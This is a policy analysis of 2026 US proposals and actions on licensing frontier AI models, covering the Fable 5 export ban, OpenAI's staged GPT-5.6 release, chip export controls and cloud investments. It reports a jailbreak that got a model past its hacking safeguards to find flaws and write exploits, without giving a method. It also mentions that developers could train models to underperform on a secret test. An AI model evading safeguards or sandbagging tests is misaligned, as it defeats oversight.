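A proposal for full licensing returned to Congress on 3 December 2026, when Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that developers of advanced models would need approval before releasing them, and that private organisations would verify the models. In an earlier essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring all companies to have them. If his bill applied that requirement to every company, the monitors could be a heavy burden on a lab with 40 employees.

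Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

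Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the bills, mainly because it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or how much the company puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

A uniform limit on growth would keep a lab that is two years behind OpenAI from ever catching up, because the lab would have to improve faster than OpenAI to do so. CAISI could avoid this by applying the limit only to models at the frontier. The bill would leave that decision to officials, and it would be one of the most important for competition under the act.

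Trahan's milder revision of the FRONTIER Act keeps the licensed auditors and the power to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers on matters such as audits and incident reports, but the revision lets stronger state laws stand, as do the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. The bill also lost its Republican support, since Obernolte had not signed on to the revision by 4 December, although Trahan said the two were still talking.

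The table compares the proposals. It leaves out the Great American AI Act because the FRONTIER Act took over its rules on frontier models.

| Proposal | Consent needed? | Stage covered | Coverage and small firms | Who could stop a model | Status, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Yes | Development | Advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses; no size exemption | Licensing body | Framework only |
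| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | No, but testing is compulsory | Release | Over 10²⁶ operations; no size exemption | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Sent to Senate committee |
| Secure AI Act (2026) | No | 21 days' government access | Frontier models | Nobody | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | No | Training, internal use and release | Over 10²⁶ operations; audits only for larger developers | Commerce Secretary; a court can review final orders | Introduced in House; since revised |
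| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | No | Operation | Most powerful systems | Homeland Security Secretary | Introduced in House |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | No | Mainly release | Frontier developers | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Never introduced |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | No, but models must meet federal standards | Internal use and release | Frontier models | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
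| MONITOR Act (2026) | Yes | Release | Advanced models | Federal regulator, by refusing approval | Introduced in Senate |

Only the 2023 framework and the MONITOR Act pass the first test of a licence, since only they would require a developer to wait for approval. The many uses of the word "license" in the FRONTIER Act refer to licensing auditors. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a licence without being one, because a developer could proceed unless its model failed the standards or the Secretary objected.

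The difference between a licence and a veto matters most when the agency has too few staff. A developer that needs a licence has to wait until someone reads its application, but under a veto it can release its model unless the agency objects. A new lab with one product would therefore much prefer the veto, while someone worried about a catastrophe would prefer the licence. The SAFE AI Act lies somewhere in between, because officials would have to test a model first, and a shortage of testers could delay it.

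On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for binding safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The July version of the FRONTIER Act did not fully meet the last demand, and Trahan's revision does not fully meet the first. The SAFE AI Act appears to meet all three, if government evaluators count as independent auditors. Its sponsors call it a floor for state laws rather than a ceiling in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office.

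Hashim and colleagues point out a weakness in the act's timing. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI and Anthropic may release several generations of models in that time. The delay would at least give a start-up founded on the day the act passed time to prepare.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Since October 2025, when he was still President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks has accused Anthropic of promoting regulation for its own benefit. He wrote on X that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups.

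Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported a California law that spared firms with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. His first point is strong, because the California law requires very little of a new lab. His second is weaker, because start-ups that train their own models compete with Anthropic. The company could want them gone while still profiting from start-ups that buy Claude to build products such as legal-research tools.

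The dispute resumed after Amodei published a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposed a general pause in AI development but called for a law requiring frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and allow evaluators on their premises. Under the law, the government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called this plan regulatory capture too.

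The waiting period would probably hurt Anthropic more than a newcomer. It limits how a company uses a model in its own research, and the leading companies rely most on AI for their research. A small lab could still sell its model during the wait. But much depends on whether "much stronger" means stronger than the best model in the world or stronger than the developer's own last model. Under the first definition, the rule would apply only at the frontier. Under the second, a new lab would have to wait after every large improvement, however far behind it was. The White House's voluntary commitments changed from the first definition to the second between July and September 2023.

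The power to block training is more troubling for newcomers. Anthropic can survive a cancelled training run because it has other models to sell, while the San Francisco lab has planned only one. Anthropic's lobbyists would also have more influence over how officials define a risky run. This does not prove that Amodei's motive is commercial, and his motive would not settle whether the rules are good. The rules should be judged by whether their final text exempts companies too small or too far behind to pose the danger, which cannot be checked yet because the proposal exists only in an essay.

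Safety advocates, by contrast, objected that Anthropic's leaked draft bill was too weak, especially because evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or models. It would have overridden state frontier AI laws and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim considers its provisions on security and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's, but argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is under existing law.

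The draft would have restrained the regulator on behalf of every developer, including Anthropic's competitors. This is a different kind of capture from the one Sacks describes, in which Anthropic seeks strict rules to crush those competitors. A company could want both at different times, but the leaked text supports only the accusation that Anthropic tried to restrain the regulator. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's own clashes with the Trump administration, and quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's view that the company feared rules enforced against itself more than it worried about rules for everyone. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

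None of these proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. Any still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress that month, which should help bills that leave state laws in place. Such a bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

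## Government control of model releases in 2026

The Trump administration blocked two frontier models while Congress was debating whether the government should have that power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to switch them off for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a new model at the government's request. Critics called this de facto licensing.

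### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, so it let only a handful of organisations use the model.

Until then, the administration had promised to leave AI developers alone. That spring, some officials publicly compared their oversight plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, although a draft order from May ruled out licensing. The White House shelved that draft, and President Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

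The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary programme in which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and help them choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The 30 days would come before those partners got the model, so the public might have to wait longer than that.

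The order adds that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use the order itself to require a licence, but it does not stop them from using powers they hold under other laws.

Biden's 2023 order used a published compute threshold. Trump's order relies on what a model can do, as assessed by a secret test that developers can't run themselves. The Congressional Research Service also noted that a voluntary review has gaps if major developers decline to take part. Events ten days after the signing made refusing to take part look much less attractive.

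### The ban on Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners to help them defend software, and Fable 5 went on general sale. Fable had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers took part in thousands of hours of attempts to break these safeguards before the launch.

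Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Anthropic could not let foreign nationals anywhere in the world use either model without a licence from the Commerce Department, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept selling its older models.

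The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had used one to make Fable identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about this, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

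The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks publicly defended the ban. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his claims that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. When it later repeated the Amazon test, several models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small, older Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but anyone with access to the other models could check them.

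One official gave a different reason for the ban, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Fixing one jailbreak would not have addressed that concern. The official also confirmed that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

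On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce dropped the licence requirement in exchange for security commitments.

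In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, warn the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint tests. The order of 2 June had invited developers to offer early access voluntarily. Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years, so it might well have offered more access anyway, but it made this offer at the end of an 18-day ban.

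### How export law can end access inside the country

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export certain civilian technology that also has military or intelligence uses. The department usually does this through public rules, but it can also send an individual company a confidential "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says officials have used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

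The rules also apply within the United States to "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled technology to a French engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to France. A ban on deemed exports still allows American customers to use the technology, but they lost access because a company that cannot tell them apart from foreigners has to turn everyone away.

It is doubtful that the law reaches this far. A company makes a deemed export when it "releases" technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use a chatbot probably isn't a release, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The strongest counterargument is distillation, in which a rival collects a great many of the model's answers and trains its own model on them. But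 the rules do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

The rules cited in the letter were also an odd fit for the ban. One concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the ban applied equally to a Canadian student. The other, which lets agencies impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, seems closer to the facts.

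Rozenshtein finds parts of the government's case plausible. Model weights are clearly technology, so the department could probably stop Anthropic from giving them to foreign staff. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled information if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. Neither argument easily supports a ban on all foreign use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it.

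No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a small company that had built its product on Fable, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers under export law. Legion dropped the case after the ban ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm representing it.

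Future challengers would face the same timing problem, because a ban can achieve its purpose in three weeks and lawsuits seldom move that fast. They would also have fewer arguments than usual. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency for acting unreasonably. They could still argue that Commerce had gone beyond what Congress allowed or violated the Constitution.

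Courts can act quickly when they see a strong case. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A judge stopped the sanctions from taking effect, according to EFF, a civil-liberties group that considers them unconstitutional retaliation.

### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 26 June. Instead, it gave them to around 20 companies that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). To choose the companies, OpenAI sent the government the names of customers and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

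OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company limited the release at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI expected cooperating to be the quickest way to a broad release. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" when he introduced it on X.

The administration may have done more than make a request. According to Techopedia, Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn him not to release the model publicly without approval. Altman had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

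OpenAI's own tests had found that Sol, the strongest of the three models, was below the company's "critical" level of danger for cyber attacks. In trials on the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs but did not turn them into a complete working attack. The government did not publicly explain its concerns or what had changed by July.

### The unpublished framework and the releases since

The administration finished the voluntary framework around its deadline of 1 August and decided not to publish it. On 4 August it went through the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

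The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national-security risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the government may review a model for up to 30 days, and they prefer to receive it when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access.

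The companies at the meeting had only a limited advantage, because they could not take the document with them. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that the White House had shared an earlier draft, which companies marked up, but did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version, so they were "essentially relying on memory". One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

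Secrecy about the test itself is easier to defend. A published list of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do deliberately badly on it. But neither risk is a reason to withhold the procedure, such as whom to contact, who makes the decision and how a developer can object. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. It had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

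Companies have continued to release models. On 1 September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale, since replaced by Fable 5.2, and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. OpenAI released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest cyber risk level. By OpenAI's own measure, Astra was more dangerous than Sol, which the government had held back. Officials may have relaxed after strengthening their defences, or they may have reviewed Astra privately before the launch, but the public cannot tell which. No further ban on a model had been made public by early December.

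### Whether this amounts to licensing

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, told Fortune that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) compares AI to medicine by imagining a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator. Officials there boast that they would never license drugs, until a drug company comes to them with a warning.

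The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, makes the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the secret threshold, the export ban, the approval of OpenAI's customers and the later clearance together had that effect, because every developer now knows the possible consequences of a refusal. It worries most about favouritism; for instance, the government could secretly give one political party's campaign early access to a new model and deny it to the other. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

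People with very different politics agree. Adam Thierer of the generally pro-market R Street Institute told Fortune that the administration was "concocting" a behind-closed-doors licensing regime, likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay by sceptics of licensing, suggests that the affair may even suit Anthropic, because it sets a precedent for the formal licences the company is said to want. That seems less plausible given that Anthropic lost a flagship product for nearly three weeks.

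The administration defends its actions by saying that the framework is voluntary and that the Anthropic case was an emergency. A senior official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Sacks wrote at the time that officials wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and get Fable back on sale as soon as possible. The controls ended once Anthropic had a fix.

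This defence works fairly well for Fable. An order to recall cars with faulty brakes is not a licensing scheme for cars. Similarly, Anthropic had put Fable on sale without asking for permission, and the government acted on a specific complaint. But a recall normally rests on a published standard and evidence that others can examine, and Anthropic received neither with the letter. The defence works badly for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had not yet released the model and the government named no fault in it. Even Sacks seemed uneasy after the request to OpenAI, warning that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

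The four tests give different answers for the written policy and for what officials did.

| Test | Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May the firm go ahead without consent? | Yes | Anthropic did, and lost access to its customers; OpenAI waited for clearance |
| Does it apply to training or release? | Release, with limits on staff use during a review | Release, and use by Anthropic's foreign staff |
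| Which firms does it cover? | Makers of closed models above a secret level of capability | Two of the leading developers |
| What happens to a firm that refuses? | No penalty | An export licence requirement, backed by criminal and civil penalties |

The last row matters most. Anthropic turned down a request and lost its two best products within hours. When OpenAI received a request two weeks later, it agreed. These events are good evidence of de facto licensing in June and July, at least for the leading developers.

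Another explanation is that the government was punishing a company it disliked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the ban and used it to defend the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. At the time, officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The request to OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, suggests that hostility was not the only reason. Hostility may still have affected how harshly the government acted, since it threatened Anthropic with prosecution but made its request to OpenAI by phone.

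The evidence is weaker for the months since August. No developer is known to have refused a review, which could mean that the reviews are easy to accept or that developers are afraid to refuse. Several bills in Congress would settle the matter by writing into law a power to block models, with written grounds and a role for the courts.

### What secret standards would mean for a new lab

So far the government has applied these controls only to established companies, and only after they had trained their models. Nobody needed permission to start a training run. The ban on foreign staff came closest to limiting development, since it shut some of Anthropic's researchers out of the model they were supposed to fix. A young lab with 40 employees, half of them foreign, might find such a ban harder to work around than a company with thousands.

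No review of a newly founded lab has become public. Mondaq names five developers that have submitted models to CAISI, the same five that have testing agreements, and the youngest of them, xAI, was not a typical start-up. Sources told Axios that the August framework would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. A lab a year behind the leaders can therefore expect to release its models without a review, which gives it a small advantage over the leaders.

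The position changes if the hypothetical San Francisco lab, which has raised $2 billion, catches up. It spends $50 million a month, so a full 30-day review would cost it up to $50 million, or 2.5 per cent of its capital. A delay as long as OpenAI's would cost about $22 million. A ban as long as Fable's would cost roughly $30 million in spending, and the lab would have no older model to sell in the meantime.

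The lab could survive any of these delays but would struggle to plan for them. Unlike under the state laws, it can't tell from its compute budget whether its model will be covered. The June order lets a developer ask about a model still under development, which would help a great deal if the answer came early. But sources told Axios in September that the White House had still not explained how to engage the government or who would review the models. Anthropic can ask the officials it already works with, but the founders of a new lab may not know whom to contact.

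Knowing the rules might not have helped much either. Anthropic let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the government still banned the model three days after its release. A new lab could do everything officials ask and still not know whether their approval would last.

The lab could avoid the framework by publishing its model's weights, because open models are exempt. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people expect the exemption to help smaller developers catch up, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The exemption is strange as a safety policy, since nobody can recall published weights. If the framework pushed a capable new lab towards open release, the government would lose the power it had just used against Anthropic.

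The controls also affected start-ups that train no models of their own. Legion, which had built its platform around Fable, lost access overnight. The 13-day GPT-5.6 preview gave about 20 companies a short head start in building on the new model. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions of the framework, so they had little chance to object to how trusted partners would be chosen.

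Some investors reacted badly to the June events. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that they were "hugely bearish", meaning that investors might value labs less if the government could delay their best products. He made this prediction within days of the OpenAI request, and the funding figures since June are a better guide to what investors did. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

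## Chip controls, competition enforcement and public computing

A government can change who builds frontier AI without regulating models, because a lab that cannot buy or rent enough chips cannot train a frontier model. The United States has repeatedly restricted Chinese companies' access to chips. It has done much less to reduce cloud companies' control over computing at home or to supply computing itself.

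### How an export licence for chips works

Before exporting chips, Nvidia, or a company that builds servers around its chips, has to check how powerful the chips are, which country they are going to, who will use them and for what. If the export needs a licence, the seller, not the lab, applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

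Officials may start from a published presumption of approval or denial, which they need a reason to depart from, or they may use case-by-case review, which has no default. A presumption of denial works much like a ban, because few companies will plan a data centre around chips that officials will probably refuse them.

The rules measure chips by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so dividing a threshold by that figure gives the equivalent number of H100s.

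Controls on advanced chips for China began in October 2022. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 a seller has also needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the chips are going to another country, such as Malaysia.

The United States loosened its chip export policy for China in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a move from presumed denial to case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200, if the seller certifies, among other things, that US supply is sufficient. That condition protects American labs from having to outbid Chinese ones.

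### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced a rule that required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, and then exempted its friends. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) sets out three tiers of countries:

- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence.
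- **Tier 2** was most of the world, including India, Poland and Brazil. Officials would presume approval until a country had received about 50,000 high-end chips, and then refuse. A country could double its allocation by giving the American government certain assurances.
- **Tier 3** was China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others, where officials would presume denial from the first chip.

A buyer in Tier 2 could still import about 1,700 chips a year outside the allocation. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed in earlier examples, 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

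The rule also covered finished models, which no American export control had done before, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. It applied to the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including models that foreign labs had trained on chips made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists the exceptions. Companies from the United States and certain allies could move such weights to most countries without a licence but had to store them securely. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best open one.

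Suppose the San Francisco lab with $2 billion had been in Warsaw instead. Its training run would have needed 60,000 H100s, more than Poland's initial allocation. It could have tried to rent them in Germany, but data centres that bought chips under the allies' exception had to promise not to let companies from outside Tier 1 rent enough computing to train a closed model above the threshold. If it had trained the model in the United States, it would have needed a licence to bring the weights home, and officials would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

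The rule would have come close to making that lab get a licence to train, which no American rule has ever required of an American lab. The lab's simplest way to avoid this would have been to publish its weights.

The rule never excluded anyone, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said that it would not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

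Formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule took another 18 months, during which companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese AI companies may have acquired Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without the necessary licences. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded sellers that the headquarters test predated the rule and remained in force.

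### Renting chips from abroad

Chinese companies could still rent chips that they could not buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how companies such as Megaspeed filled data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies, without the chips ever entering China.

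A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop this. Sellers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to only about 760 H100s, counted at one data centre or across several linked ones.

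A cluster of that size would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so it is impractical for the largest training runs. But DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of V3, the model on which it built R1, and 760 similar chips could do that in five months. A Chinese lab could therefore train a model of early-2025 quality abroad without anyone needing a licence, but it would struggle to keep up with the frontier.

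Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says officials will decide on licences case by case and exempts the commercial recommender systems of online shops and social media.

How strict this is in practice will depend on who handles the applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by TechSpot, read this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted it "to the bitter end".

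The Chinese start-up Moonshot could be among the first labs affected. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The forecast comes from unnamed sources and was made a week after the rule took effect, and some data centres may yet get licences. Still, no other rule has led to such a specific prediction of harm to a new lab.

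Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, was already behind schedule with its next flagship model, and the new rule could delay it further, into 2027. One of the sources blamed the existing delay partly on private companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their safeguards against distillation.

The November rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the sellers file reports. Because a Brazilian lab would need a licence to build its own cluster in São Paulo and Amazon would not, the lab would probably rent computing from Amazon.

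| Builder | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Rules in force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American lab, chips in the United States | No licence | No licence |
| French lab, chips in France | No licence, once the buyer had certified compliance | No licence |
| Brazilian lab, its own chips in Brazil | Licence, with a national limit of about 50,000 chips | Licence, with no fixed limit |
| Chinese lab, buying chips | Presumed denial | Licence; case-by-case review for some chips, including the H200 |
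| Chinese lab, renting abroad | Large rentals restricted | Supplier needs a licence above about 760 chips |

The controls may even help American start-ups a little, because data centres that lose Chinese customers have to find others. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American clients and the rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 per cent from its end-of-October price of $7.72 an hour. A few weeks of prices are weak evidence, especially after a year in which chip rents mostly rose.

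### Cloud companies as investors

A new American lab can legally buy as many chips as it likes, but it often gets its computing from a cloud company that has invested in one of its rivals. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

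By then Microsoft had reportedly put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. In return the cloud companies received large stakes, shares of revenue and, in some cases, exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions. The developers also had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services, which FTC staff called "circular spending".

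This arrangement makes an investment cheaper for a cloud company than for a venture fund. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a lab and requires it to spend $800 million of that on the cloud company's computing services, which cost $400 million to provide. The cloud company's net outlay is $600 million for a stake that would cost a venture fund the full $1 billion. This puts a fund competing for the same shares at a serious disadvantage that is unrelated to AI regulation.

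The developers got discounts on computing, and FTC staff worried that cloud companies might limit the computing they offered to other labs. Some agreements let the partners place engineers in each other's companies, and the deals could leave fewer skilled people for everyone else. The three cloud companies also learned about their partners' models, finances and customers, and FTC staff noted that all three were building models of their own. Contracts and technical differences could make it hard for a developer to move to another cloud.

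FTC staff presented most of these as risks to watch. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and they had studied only three partnerships. Those partnerships also helped two young labs reach the frontier. Without Microsoft's money, OpenAI might not have built GPT-4, and it is hard to name another investor who would have offered it as much in 2019 or 2023. The deals probably made it easier for the first few labs to enter the market and harder for later ones, since few cloud companies are large enough to make such deals.

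### What enforcement followed

The FTC study is not known to have led to any public enforcement case. The staff report appeared three days before President Trump took office, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still called the report's significance uncertain that August. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. But the FTC continued a broad investigation of Microsoft that reportedly covers cloud computing and AI.

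The Justice Department also softened its position on AI investments. After winning its monopoly case over Google's search engine, it had asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. In March 2025 it dropped that demand and asked only for advance notice of future investments. In September the judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app and ordered it to share some search data with qualified rivals. These remedies could help a new lab that has a search product, but they don't lower the cost of training a model.

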